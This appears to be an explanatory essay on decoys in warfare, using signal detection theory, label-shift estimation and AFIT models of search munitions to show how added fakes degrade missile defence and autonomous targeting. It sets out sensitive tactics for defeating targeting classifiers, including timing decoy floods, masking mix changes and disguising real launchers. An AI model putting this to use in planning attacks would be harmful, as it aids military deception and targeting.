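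Suppose a missile releases one warhead in a balloon and ten empty balloons that no sensor can tell from it. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the defender's precision is the share of balloons with a warhead inside, 1 in 11. The only system now protecting the continental United States from such missiles, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, has 44 interceptors. The American Physical Society expects the system's operators to fire four or five at each object they cannot rule out. At four each, the 11 balloons would use up every interceptor.

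### The dispute over missile-defence decoys

The American Physical Society concluded that the system will not be reliable against anything beyond the simplest attacks over the 15 years its study considered, largely because it cannot dependably tell warheads from decoys. Frederick Lamb, who chaired the study, discussed its findings again in a seminar on Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in 2025 (Lamb (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal*). Official advisers at the National Academies had raised the same problem in 2012, and the study quotes their statement that "no practical missile defense system can avoid the need for midcourse discrimination".

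Flight tests have not settled how closely a decoy must resemble a warhead. The interceptors hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and 2024. Some tests included decoys, but the testers made these much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor in advance to use the difference. As of 2021, no test had included complex countermeasures, but the Pentagon's testing office says the system has shown it can stop a small number of missiles that carry simple countermeasures.

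Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reports that the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disagreed with the first edition of the study. CSIS has since argued at greater length that good decoys are much harder to build than critics assume, mainly disputing a 2000 study by the Union of Concerned Scientists. CSIS points out that the United States took almost a decade to develop chaff and that by 1991 a single test flight could cost $100 million. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested inflatable decoys against its own experimental missile defence. The system's chief designer later wrote that its operators could tell the decoys from the warhead and intercepted the missile early, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

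Testing is the main difficulty in this argument. A country with no advanced missile defence of its own has nothing realistic to try its decoys against. If the country tests them in flight, the United States may be able to watch and collect the data needed to defeat them. The Americans could then update their software without the country knowing that its decoys had stopped working.

CSIS also notes that US-built defences in Ukraine have intercepted Russian missiles that carry countermeasures. *Russia Deploys Missile Decoys in Ukraine* (Gluck, 2022) describes one such device, which the short-range Iskander-M missile releases and which gives off both radio signals and heat. The interceptions show that these devices do not always work. They provide little evidence about balloons in space, because the Patriot system intercepts missiles inside the atmosphere, where light decoys fall behind the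 missile.

CSIS and the American Physical Society are also discussing partly different devices. Much of the history CSIS recounts concerns chaff and decoys meant to survive re-entry, which are difficult to design. The American Physical Society is most concerned about balloons that only have to work in space. It thinks a country might be able to test a balloon around a warhead adequately in a laboratory, where nobody could watch. But balloons can fail too, as the Soviet test of 1961 showed.

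CSIS makes a good case that a country like North Korea could not be sure its decoys would work. But the United States could not be sure either, and the uncertainty matters more for the defence because one nuclear warhead that gets through can destroy a city. The decoys may also improve. The Heritage Foundation, which supports missile defence, says in *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* that North Korean or Iranian countermeasures may one day be as sophisticated as those of Russia or China.

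### A second look

The shooter can respond by firing only at objects identified as targets in two separate looks. If the looks are independent, this raises the likelihood ratio from 18 to 324 but lowers the detection rate from 90 to 81 percent.

How much this helps depends on how many decoys pass the second look. The table uses the same 100 tanks, 900 pieces of clutter and 100 decoys as before. Half of the decoys pass the first look.

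| Objects called real | Tanks | Clutter | Decoys | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one look | 90 | 45 | 50 | 49% |
| After a second look that 5% of decoys pass | 81 | 2 | 3 | 94% |
| After a second look that 50% of decoys pass | 81 | 2 | 25 | 75% |
| After a second look that 90% of decoys pass | 81 | 2 | 45 | 63% |

In the last row, the decoys pass the second look as often as tanks do. Precision still improves, but only because the second look removes clutter. Without the clutter, precision would be 64 percent both before the second look (90 out of 140) and after it (81 out of 126), so the second look would reject nine real tanks without improving precision.

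This gives the deceiver a reason to build decoys that fool more than one sensor, as the Iskander's do with radio signals and heat. The U.S. Army's *Like Moths to a False Flame* points out that a command post has both a physical and a technical signature. A cluster of empty tents might fool a drone's camera, but a shooter that also listened for radio traffic would detect none. Adding a transmitter would make the decoy more expensive, so the deceiver would have to weigh the added cost against the extra false alarms.

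The American Physical Society notes that firing more interceptors improves the odds only if the attempts fail for independent reasons. If the sensors have mistaken an empty balloon for the warhead, a second interceptor aimed at the same balloon is wasted as well.

A possible second look can also affect how many decoys are worth deploying. Gans (2026), in *Calibrated Bait*, models this for computer security, where a company plants fake passwords among real ones and learns of an intruder when someone uses a fake. The company would like to plant so many that the intruder is only just willing to try one. But checking a password first is also most valuable to the intruder at that proportion of fakes. If almost all the passwords were real, a check would seldom change the intruder's decision, and if almost all were fake, the intruder would leave them alone.

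Gans shows that when checking a password takes moderate effort, the company may have to lower the share of fakes among the passwords the intruder is willing to use. The intruder then benefits from being able to check, even if it never checks. A missile force that could send a drone to inspect each launcher before firing might benefit in the same way, although Gans's model does not cover weapons.

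### Sensors that measure material and movement

A second sensor can check what an object is made of. *Hyperspectral* cameras record many narrow bands of light, which different materials reflect in different proportions. According to *Hyperspectral Imaging* (2025), an introduction to the technology, these cameras can expose camouflage and synthetic materials that an ordinary or thermal camera would miss.

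Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, tried a related approach on scale models. They photographed metal and plastic versions of a tank and a missile vehicle, along with a jeep, from a drone with three cameras. One camera recorded 25 bands of red and near-infrared light, another recorded heat, and the third recorded polarisation, which varies with a surface's material and texture. A separate detector searched each camera's images. The system accepted a vehicle if at least two detectors found it, or if one found it with very high confidence.

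| | Vehicles found | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Heat camera | 52% | 87% |
| Multispectral camera | 59% | 92% |
| Polarisation camera | 62% | 92% |
| All three combined | 70% | 90% |

Combining the cameras found more vehicles but was no more precise than the best single camera. A two-out-of-three vote is more lenient than requiring every sensor to agree, because it can still accept a vehicle that one camera misses. The cameras tended to make different mistakes. In one scene the heat camera missed a metal tank, since metal gives off little infrared radiation, and in woodland the multispectral detector reported plastic tanks that were not there.

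These results are only limited evidence about decoys in war. The system had to detect and classify all five kinds of model, and its overall precision does not show how often it mistook a plastic tank for a metal one. The dataset also had nearly as many images of plastic tanks as of metal ones, a decoy ratio of about 1. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that scale models differ from real vehicles in the field.

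A vessel's movement can also provide a second check. Houthi forces have used fishing boats as camouflage in attacks on ships in the Red Sea, and a camera system may correctly identify an attacking craft as a fishing boat. Reifschneider therefore used the vessel's track to check whether it was moving as a boat of that type normally would. The most useful measure was the *closing rate*, or how fast the distance between the boat and the protected site shrinks. The closing-rate check caught 94 to 95 percent of simulated attackers that were disguised as recreational craft and headed straight for the site at 15 to 20 knots, while a check on speed alone caught about 12 percent.

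An attacker that knows about these checks can avoid them by approaching slowly. Staying below the closing-rate limit from six nautical miles out would take at least 31 minutes, which gives patrols more time to inspect it. The attacker can also head to one side of the site and turn in late, which may leave only about a minute of warning. No recordings of real attacks were available, so Reifschneider joined simulated final approaches to recorded tracks of harmless boats, using ships' own position broadcasts in place of radar data.

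He also tested printed patches designed to confuse the camera's software. They hid the boat from the camera in up to 29 percent of attempts, but none of the 420 attempts made the software label an attacking boat as harmless. A boat hidden from the camera still appears on radar, and the mismatch can raise an alarm. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (2025), another maritime study, likewise found that combining several inputs cut the losses from successful patch and spoofing attacks by up to 100 percent. Combining inputs helps less against a well-built physical decoy, which can fool the camera and the radar in the same way.

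### How long a decoy keeps working

Maurin argues that a copied signature may work when the shooter first encounters it, but that a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to label it as fake. He adds that even a rejected decoy might use up analysts' attention or some of the classifier's capacity. He describes both effects as hypotheses.

If he is right about learning, the best choice of decoy changes over time. The detailed decoy, which costs $8,000 and passes as real half the time, costs $16,000 per false alarm. Once the shooter has learned to reject 95 percent of them, that figure rises to $160,000, and the crude $1,000 dummy is much better value. The deceiver would therefore have to keep changing the design or use several designs from the start.

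Learning to tell decoys from real targets depends on confirmed examples, which some shooters can get more easily than others. An air-defence unit can examine the wreckage of the drones it shoots down, but a missile force that fires at launchers far behind enemy lines may never find out what it hit.

A deceiver can also make a real target look like a decoy. If a classifier has been trained to reject a particular inflatable launcher, a crew could cover a working launcher with the same printed fabric, and the classifier would probably reject it too.

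## Setting the threshold when the enemy sets the mix

In the examples so far, the shooter kept the same threshold however many fakes the deceiver put out. The shooter could instead raise the threshold, so that the classifier accepts fewer decoys but misses more tanks. Signal detection theory has a rule for how far to raise it, but using the rule requires knowing the share of real targets, which the deceiver partly controls and has good reason to hide.

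### The best threshold for a known mix

Suppose the classifier has just scored an object. If correct decisions cost nothing, the shooter should call the object real when

probability that it is real × cost of a miss > probability that it is fake × cost of a false alarm

The odds that the object is real are the odds before the classifier looked at it, prevalence / (1 − prevalence), multiplied by the likelihood ratio of its score. Putting this into the inequality gives the rule:

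call it real if likelihood ratio > ((1 − prevalence) / prevalence) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The likelihood ratio in this rule is the height of the real-target curve at a single score divided by the height of the fake curve at that score. A ratio of 5 means that a real target is five times as likely as a fake to get that score. The ratio in the earlier sections, the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, instead averages over all the scores above the threshold.

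The first factor on the right is the number of fakes per real target. If the deceiver doubles the fakes, the shooter should demand twice as much evidence before firing. The second factor depends only on how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss, so the shooter has to decide how many wasted missiles would be as bad as missing one tank, but not what a tank is worth. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) gives a fuller version that also assigns values to correct decisions. A weapon that can fire only once needs a different rule, because a false alarm also ends its search.

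Cárdenas and colleagues show the rule on a ROC graph by drawing straight lines through operating points with the same expected cost. The slope of these lines is the right-hand side of the rule, and the best operating point is where the highest line touches the curve. Adding fakes makes the lines steeper, so this point moves towards the bottom left corner, where the system flags nothing. Once the lines are steeper than every part of the curve, the best point is the corner itself, and the shooter would do better to ignore the classifier.

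### Wasted missiles or spared tanks

Suppose the scores of fakes and tanks follow bell curves of equal width, with peaks at 0 for fakes and 2 for tanks, measured in standard deviations. Suppose also that missing a tank is as bad as wasting a missile. With 100 tanks and 100 fakes, the rule requires a likelihood ratio of 1, which puts the threshold midway between the peaks, where the curves cross. The detection rate is then 84 percent and the false-alarm rate 16 percent.

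The deceiver then adds 1,800 fakes of the same quality, so that only 5 percent of the objects are real.

| | Tanks found | Tanks missed | False alarms | Precision | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fakes, threshold at midpoint | 84 | 16 | 16 | 84% | 32 |
| 1,900 fakes, same threshold | 84 | 16 | 301 | 22% | 317 |
| 1,900 fakes, new best threshold | 32 | 68 | 13 | 71% | 81 |
| 1,900 fakes, never firing | 0 | 100 | 0 | – | 100 |

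With 19 fakes per tank, the rule requires a likelihood ratio of 19. For these curves the likelihood ratio is e raised to the power 2 × (score − 1), which reaches 19 at a score of about 2.47, above the typical tank's score of 2. At a score of 2 the likelihood ratio is only 7.4, so with prior odds of 1 to 19, the chance that the object is real is 28 percent. The shooter therefore holds its fire at most of the tanks it sees, although the classifier works as well as before.

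The deceiver gains whichever threshold the shooter chooses. If the shooter leaves the threshold alone, it wastes 285 more missiles than before. If it moves the threshold, precision recovers to 71 percent, but another 52 tanks escape. Moving it is still the better choice with the two kinds of error weighted as they are here, but the shooter now makes only 19 fewer errors than if it never fired. With 9,900 fakes, the best threshold would find about 10 of the 100 tanks.

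If missing a tank is instead as bad as wasting 19 missiles, the two factors in the rule cancel and the threshold should stay at the midpoint, even with 1,900 fakes. The shooter then finds 84 tanks and wastes 301 missiles.

Missile defences are an extreme case. In *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, Wilkening (1999) considers a US requirement to destroy 95 percent of an attack with 95 percent confidence. He calculates that for 20 warheads this means about a two-in-three chance that none gets through. The defence then has to stop each warhead with a probability of about 98 percent, so its classifier can miss at most 2 percent of them even if the interceptors never fail. With the two bell curves above, a threshold low enough for that would also pass 52 percent of decoys. In an attack with 20 warheads and 100 decoys, the defence would classify 72 objects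 as warheads. It would need almost 290 interceptors to fire four at each, the number given in the requirement. Wilkening adds that a defence with little information about enemy warheads and decoys may have to set its threshold low for that reason alone.

### When missiles are limited

A shooter that cannot decide how to weigh missed targets against false alarms can instead set the highest false-alarm rate it will tolerate and maximize the detection rate within that limit. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. *Gravitational-Wave Data Analysis. Formalism and Sample Applications* (2007), which covers the search for faint signals in noise, notes that this approach also leads to a test of the likelihood ratio, with only the threshold chosen differently. But a limit on the rate doesn't limit the number of false alarms. With the curves in the example, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent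 gives a detection rate of 37 percent and wastes 19 missiles if there are 1,900 fakes and 99 if there are 9,900.

The shooter can also fit the threshold to its stock of missiles. Weiner and Rocklin (1994), in *Discrimination Performance Requirements for Ballistic Missile Defense*, did this at Lincoln Laboratory with the same model of two equal bell curves. They chose the threshold so that the expected number of shots equals the number of interceptors:

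interceptors = real targets × detection rate + fakes × false-alarm rate

Suppose the shooter in the tank example has 100 missiles. With 100 fakes, it fires all its missiles at the midpoint threshold, 84 at tanks and 16 at fakes. With 1,900 fakes, the same threshold flags 385 objects, and if the shooter fired at random among them, it would hit only about 22 tanks. If it raises the threshold to about 1.95, only about 100 objects are flagged, and it fires 52 missiles at tanks and 48 at fakes. That is more than twice as many tanks as at the old threshold, but 32 fewer than with 100 fakes.

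A shooter that can see every object before it fires doesn't need a threshold. It can rank the objects and fire at the 100 with the highest scores, without knowing what share of them are real. Weiner and Rocklin examined an attack of two warheads and four decoys against two interceptors. The defence did best when it could wait for the whole attack to appear, and worst when it had to decide on each object as it arrived. A missile force that finds launchers one at a time over several weeks also has to decide on each one as it appears.

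Their model also lets the attacker choose the mix of warheads and decoys. The defence first builds its sensors and interceptors, then the attacker loads its missiles, and finally the defence sets its threshold. In one example, the attacker has room for ten warheads and can replace each with ten decoys, and the sensor's curves for warheads and decoys are three standard deviations apart. Against eight interceptors, the most damaging attack contains no decoys. As the defence adds interceptors, the share of decoys in the most damaging attack grows, although fewer warheads get through. In another example, with two layers of defence, decoys stop being worthwhile once the defence has more than 1.6 interceptors per warhead.

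The paper concludes that, beyond a certain quality of discrimination, the attacker gains nothing by using decoys. One reason is that the attacker must give up a warhead for every ten decoys. An army that sets out inflatable tanks still has all its real tanks, so it has less reason to stop adding decoys.

### The minimax threshold

A shooter that does not know the mix can choose the threshold that limits its losses under the worst possible mix. This is the *minimax* threshold, because it minimises the maximum loss. The average loss per object is

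prevalence × (miss rate × cost of a miss) + (1 − prevalence) × (false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm)

This is a weighted average of the two quantities in brackets, and the deceiver chooses the weights. If one quantity is larger, the deceiver can increase the average by shifting the mix towards it. The shooter can prevent this by choosing the threshold at which the two are equal, because the weights then make no difference. *Design of Data-Driven Mathematical Laws for Optimal Statistical Classification Systems* (2016) calls this an "equalizer rule". The minimax threshold is also the best threshold for the mix that is hardest for the shooter. *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) uses this result from classic decision theory to train classifiers against an adversarial mix.

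For the two bell curves, if both errors are equally bad, the minimax threshold is the midpoint, where both error rates are 16 percent. If missing a tank is as bad as wasting ten missiles, the threshold drops to a score of about 0.25. The shooter then misses 4 percent of tanks and fires at 40 percent of fakes, losing the equivalent of 0.4 missiles per object on average, whatever the mix.

Cárdenas and colleagues describe a wireless network in which the node, the equivalent of the shooter, cannot adjust its detector. Each node listens to check that its neighbours pass on messages. The detector catches 75 percent of cheating but also raises an alarm in 50 percent of honest cases. A node that always acts on the detector is wrong half the time if its neighbour is always honest. One that always ignores it is wrong whenever the neighbour cheats. The solution is to act on the detector four times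 out of five, at random, and otherwise raise no alarm. This lowers the false-alarm rate to 40 percent and raises the miss rate to 40 percent, so the node is wrong 40 percent of the time however often its neighbour cheats.

The guarantee covers the average loss per object, but the deceiver also decides how many objects there are. The next table shows the minimax threshold applied to 100 tanks and a growing number of fakes, counting a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

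| Fakes | Errors per object | False alarms | Total errors | Total errors with the best threshold for that mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| 1,900 | 0.16 | 301 | 317 | 81 |
| 9,900 | 0.16 | 1,571 | 1,587 | 95 |

The error rate stays at 0.16 per object, but the number of wasted missiles rises about a hundredfold. Minimax theory usually assumes that the opponent chooses the proportions of real targets and decoys. An enemy who adds decoys changes both the proportions and the total number of objects, and the number of wasted missiles depends on that total.

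To cap its total losses, the shooter needs to know the largest number of fakes that the deceiver can field. Each extra fake adds to the expected loss at any given threshold, so that number is the worst case, and the safest threshold is the best one for it. If the shooter is sure that there are no more than 1,900 fakes, a threshold of 2.47 limits it to an average of 81 errors. But if there are only 100 fakes, it still makes about 69 errors at this threshold, compared with 32 at the midpoint. A deceiver who could convince the shooter that there were 1,900 fakes would save the same 52 tanks by building only 100.

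Planning for bad conditions can still help, as Cárdenas and colleagues illustrate with computer logs from a 1998 intrusion-detection test. Their detector raised an alarm whenever a program ran with an unusually long input. They assigned a penalty of 850 to a missed attack and 100 to a false alarm. In two weeks of data, with 13 attacks among 81,108 program runs, the best threshold caught every attack with an average penalty of 0.028 per run. In three other weeks, the same threshold had an average penalty of 0.069 per run, even though attacks were less than half as common. Some harmless programs had run with long inputs, and more of the attacks had used short ones.

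They then chose a new threshold, assuming that a tenth of attacks would escape and that false alarms would rise slightly. This threshold was much higher and cost only 0.027 per run in the same three weeks. They chose both assumptions themselves and present the exercise as an illustration. They also warn that a threshold chosen for conditions that never occur may do worse than an ordinary one.

### Estimating the share of real targets

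The alternative is to estimate prevalence from the classifier's own verdicts. The share of objects that it flags is

flagged share = prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate

Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If a classifier with a 90 percent detection rate and a 5 percent false-alarm rate flags 135 of 1,000 objects, the estimated share of real targets is (0.135 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 10 percent. The shooter then knows that roughly 100 of the objects are real, but not which ones.

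The flagged share would be a poor estimate of the share of real tanks. With these rates, 5 percent of objects would be flagged in a field with no tanks, and 90 percent in a field of only tanks. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) shows that the false-alarm rate and the miss rate determine the size of this error. Here, false alarms and misses cancel when a third of the objects are real, and at lower shares the flagged share is too high.

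In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018), Lipton, Wang and Smola traced this method to epidemiology in 1966 and proved that its estimates approach the true shares as the samples grow. It works with any number of classes if the two rates are replaced by a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the classifier gives each verdict for each kind of object. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate as long as its verdicts differ enough between classes. The training data must include examples of every class, and each class must look the same in the field as it did in training.

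A weak classifier gives a less certain estimate. With 1,000 objects and the rates above, the 10 percent estimate has a margin of error of about plus or minus 2.5 percentage points from chance alone. For a classifier with a detection rate of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 40 percent, the margin would be about 16 points, because the formula divides by 0.2 instead of 0.85. Dividing by a smaller number also magnifies small errors in the measured rates, a weakness that *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) also points out. The shooter should therefore make the estimate at a threshold where the two rates are far apart, even if it uses a higher threshold for firing.

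### Estimates that new decoys can mislead

The formula depends on the false-alarm rate from the test. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 objects are tanks and 900 are new decoys, which pass as real half the time. The classifier flags 90 tanks and 450 decoys, or 54 percent of the objects. The formula then gives (0.54 − 0.05) / 0.85, so the shooter believes 58 percent of the objects are real when only 10 percent are. The shooter also believes the classifier's precision is 96 percent, when it is 17 percent.

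If firing at a fake is as bad as missing a tank, a shooter facing nine fakes per tank should fire only when the likelihood ratio is at least 9. This shooter mistakenly believes there are 0.73 fakes per tank, so it fires at any ratio of at least 0.73. It lowers its threshold when it should raise it, and wastes even more missiles. A shooter that had never tried to estimate prevalence would have left its threshold unchanged.

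The deceiver could also hide new decoys from this kind of monitoring. Lipton and colleagues propose testing for a change in the mix by comparing the classifier's recent verdicts with its earlier ones. They prove that the distribution of verdicts changes if and only if the mix does, as long as each class still looks the same. Suppose the shooter faces 100 tanks and 900 pieces of clutter, and the classifier flags 13.5 percent of them. The deceiver adds 1,000 fairly crude decoys, only a little more convincing than clutter, each with a 13.5 percent chance of being flagged. The classifier now flags 270 of 2,000 objects, which is still 13.5 percent, so the formula still gives a prevalence of 10 percent. But the true prevalence has fallen to 5 percent, and precision from 67 to 33 percent.

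The full set of scores contains more information than the verdicts. Decoys of intermediate quality, for example, might produce more middling scores than any mixture of tanks and clutter would. Confirming what the flagged objects were is more informative still, but the shooter would have to reach them or see clearly what it had hit. In the first example, a shooter that inspected 50 flagged objects would expect to find about 48 tanks but would find about 8.

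### Correcting the classifier's probabilities

Many classifiers give a probability that an object is real, which depends on the mix of real and fake objects in the training data. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) describes how to correct this probability for a different mix. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of tanks and fakes gives an object an 80 percent chance of being real, or odds of 4 to 1. In a field where only 5 percent of objects are real, the corrected odds are 4 to 19, or 17 percent.

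When the new mix is unknown, their method estimates it in repeated steps. Its first estimate is the share of real targets in the training data. It then averages the probabilities over all the new objects to get a new estimate, corrects each probability to fit that estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. This is a case of *expectation–maximisation* (EM), a statistical technique in which each step makes the observed data more likely under the model.

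Saerens and colleagues trained neural networks on equal numbers of two classes and compared EM with the older method based on the confusion matrix. They used one artificial dataset and three medical ones.

| Dataset | True share of the first class | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| Artificial | 20% | 21.4% | 24.2% |
| Artificial | 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
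| Diabetes | 20% | 24.8% | 31.3% |
| Breast cancer | 20% | 18.0% | 26.2% |
| Liver disorders | 20% | 24.6% | 21.5% |

EM's estimates were closer than the older method's in every case except liver disorders, though at 50 percent the difference was very small. Correcting the probabilities also raised classification accuracy on the diabetes data from 67 to 76 percent, close to the 78 percent that the true share would have given. On the artificial data, both methods overestimated the rarer class, and no experiment used a share below 10 percent. A similar error would matter more on a battlefield with many decoys. If 5 percent of objects are real and the shooter estimates 10 percent, it will require less than half the evidence it should.

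The method assumes that the classifier's probabilities are reasonably accurate, that there are enough new objects, and that each class looks as it did in training. In the experiments, smaller samples of new objects made little difference, and EM still worked when the probabilities were somewhat inaccurate. The experiments did not test cases where a class looks different from its training examples, as happens when an enemy introduces a new decoy.

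Later methods mostly keep the assumption that only the proportions change. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) sorts the methods that use an existing classifier into the same two families, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still describes both as the state of the art. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) also starts from that assumption. When it holds, even a rough estimate of the mix can be useful. In *Shift Happens*, Heiser, Allikivi and Kull (2021) found that correcting for an approximately known mix often still improved predictions, depending on how far the mix had moved and how precise the estimate was.

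*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* relaxes the assumption by dividing each class into subclasses whose proportions can change separately. An increase in inflatables would not distort the estimate, as long as the model had learned to represent inflatables as a subclass of fakes. A decoy unlike anything in the training data would still distort it.

### Changing the mix faster than the shooter can follow

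A shooter that estimates prevalence from recent objects always learns about a change after it has happened. Suppose the deceiver always fields 100 tanks but alternates between quiet days with 100 fakes and flood days with 1,900. Suppose also that the shooter estimates the previous day's mix perfectly and sets the best threshold for it each day. It uses the two bell curves from before and weights misses and false alarms equally.

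| How the shooter sets its threshold | Errors on a quiet day | Errors on a flood day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows each day's mix in advance | 32 | 81 | 113 |
| Always at 2.47 | 69 | 81 | 150 |
| Always at the midpoint | 32 | 317 | 349 |
| Follows the previous day's mix | 69 | 317 | 386 |

Setting the threshold for the previous day's mix is worse than never adjusting it. The shooter is too cautious on quiet days, when it misses 68 tanks, and too quick to fire on flood days, when it wastes 301 missiles. Human operators also shift their thresholds as real targets become rarer or more common, so a deceiver might be able to exploit the same delay in people.

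Researchers have developed *online* methods for a mix that keeps changing. *Online Label Shift* (Baby, Garg and colleagues, 2023) presents methods that track the proportions from unlabelled data without needing to know in advance how much they will drift. In the paper's experiments, this often improved accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points. The methods also guarantee optimal *dynamic regret*, the extra loss compared with someone who knew the right mix at every step. But even the best method can detect a change only from objects that arrive after it. This delay does little harm when the change is gradual, as with the spread of a disease, but a deceiver can change the mix abruptly.

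The shooter could shorten the delay by using only the latest objects, but the estimate would be noisier. In the earlier example, the margin of about 2.5 percentage points with 1,000 objects becomes about 8 points with 100, which is nearly as large as the 10 percent being measured. How quickly the deceiver can change the mix depends on the decoys. An inflatable tank takes only minutes to set up, but a wooden dummy may take much longer to move. If the deceiver can change the mix faster than the shooter can measure it, a fixed threshold chosen for the largest plausible number of decoys may work better than one that follows the latest estimate.

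## Search munitions among false targets

A *wide area search munition* is a small aircraft with a sensor, a classifier and a warhead. It flies over an area without an operator and dives into the first object that its classifier labels as real. A missile force that wastes a missile on a decoy can still fire the rest of its stock, but a munition that dives into a decoy never reaches the targets further along its path. Adding decoys therefore reduces the number of real targets hit as well as the precision, even if the detection rate stays the same.

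Most of the published analysis comes from the US Air Force Institute of Technology (AFIT) in the early 2000s, and is mainly about where to set the threshold. According to *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002), earlier work had found that the rate of false attacks affected the success of these weapons more than anything else. An older paper, *Optimal Search Density for a Stationary Target Among Stationary False Targets*, covers where a searcher should spend its effort when it has to judge each contact at once and stop searching if it commits to one.

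### The chance of reaching the target

*Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) covers the simplest case. A munition makes one sweep over a strip of ground where nothing moves. The strip contains a single real target, equally likely to be anywhere in it, and *false targets*, meaning anything the classifier might mistake for the real one. *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles* (Kish, 2005), a dissertation on the same problem, includes decoys, civilian objects and objects of little military value in its definition of false targets.

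The false targets follow a *Poisson process*, which means they lie at random, independently of each other, with a known average density. If a strip contains *m* false targets on average, the probability that it contains none is e^−m, where e is about 2.718. With an average of one false target per strip, for example, 37 percent of strips have none.

To attack the real target, the munition has to reach it without attacking anything else first, and then recognise it. Only false targets that the classifier would call real can stop it on the way. Over the whole sweep, their average number is

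x = average number of false targets × false-alarm rate

Suppose the real target lies a fraction *s* of the way along the strip. On average, the munition passes *s* × *x* of these dangerous false targets before reaching it, so it gets there with probability e^−sx. This probability is 1 for a target at the very start of the strip and e^−x for one at the end. Since the target could be anywhere, the overall chance of reaching it is the average of e^−sx for all values of *s* between 0 and 1, which is (1 − e^−x) / x. Multiplying by the detection rate gives

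chance of attacking the target = detection rate × (1 − e^−x) / x

The munition attacks nothing if it meets no dangerous false target and fails to recognise the real one. The chance of that is (1 − detection rate) × e^−x. In all other cases it attacks a false target.

A lower threshold makes the munition more likely to recognise the target but less likely to reach it. The best compromise depends on the ROC curve, for which Kish and colleagues use a formula with a single quality parameter, *c*:

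false-alarm rate = detection rate / (c − (c − 1) × detection rate)

With this curve, the odds that the classifier accepts a real target are always *c* times the odds that it accepts a false one. When *c* is 1, the classifier does no better than guessing, and it does better as *c* rises.

In their example, *c* is 100 and the strip contains 25 false targets on average. The best constant threshold gives a detection rate of 72.3 percent and a false-alarm rate of about 2.5 percent, so *x* is about 0.64. The munition reaches the target 74 percent of the time and attacks it in 53.5 percent of sweeps. It attacks a false target in 31.8 percent of sweeps and nothing in the remaining 14.7 percent. A reusable drone that only reported detections would flag the target in 72.3 percent of sweeps. The difference of 19 percentage points is the share of sweeps in which the munition would have detected the target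 but had already destroyed itself attacking a false one.

### Four times as many false targets

Kish and colleagues' formulas can be used to calculate what happens when an enemy adds decoys, though they did not do this themselves. Suppose the enemy raises the average number of false targets from 25 to 100, using decoys no more convincing than the existing false targets. The first row of the table is the published example, and the other two apply the formulas to an average of 100 false targets.

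| False targets, on average | Detection rate | Attacks the target | Attacks a false target | Attacks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, best threshold | 72.3% | 53.5% | 31.8% | 14.7% |
| 100, same threshold | 72.3% | 26.2% | 71.6% | 2.2% |
| 100, new best threshold | 54% | 32.0% | 53.6% | 14.4% |

The classifier is equally good in both rows, but the munition hits the target less than half as often in the second. Raising the threshold, which is the general rule when the mix contains more fakes, recovers only about 6 of the 27 percentage points lost. With the higher threshold, the munition survives longer but flies past nearly half of the targets it reaches.

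A better sensor would help more. The shooter would need a quality parameter of roughly 400, four times the original, to return to about 53 percent. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, suggests that commanders could require a minimum ratio of the quality parameter to the expected number of false targets, and gives 4 as an example. The original case has exactly that ratio, and the extra decoys reduce it to 1.

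Carrying more warheads also reduces the effect of false targets. Suppose an aircraft with the same classifier and the original threshold fires one warhead at each object it flags and keeps flying until it has none left. Among 100 false targets, it would attack the real one in 26 percent of sweeps with one warhead, 47 percent with two and 70 percent with five. Adding more warheads could not raise this above 72 percent, the classifier's detection rate. Kish likewise found in a hypothetical mission that five warheads did about as well as an unlimited number.

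Decoys also do less harm when there are several real targets, because a munition that misses one may find another. In a second example from Kish and colleagues, the area contains an average of 5 real and 50 false targets. At the best threshold, the detection rate is 51.3 percent, and the munition attacks a real target in 79.3 percent of sweeps and a false one in 16.1 percent. With 200 false targets and the same threshold, it would still attack a real target in about 55 percent of sweeps, or 58 percent with the best new threshold. Adding decoys therefore helps an enemy protecting one valuable launcher more than one protecting a column of tanks.

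### Limiting attacks on the wrong objects

The best threshold in these examples is chosen only to maximise the chance of hitting a real target, so attacking a false target counts as no worse than running out of fuel. But Rosario points out that a false target could be a hospital, and Kish gives the example of a school bus. The AFIT papers therefore also look for the best threshold that keeps the probability of a false attack below a chosen limit.

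With 25 false targets, limiting attacks on false targets to 20 percent of sweeps reduces attacks on the real target fairly little. The detection rate falls from 72.3 to 56.3 percent, and the munition attacks the real target in 48.3 percent of sweeps instead of 53.5. With 100 false targets, the same limit would force the detection rate down to about 20 percent. The munition would then attack the real target in only 18 percent of sweeps and attack nothing in 62 percent.

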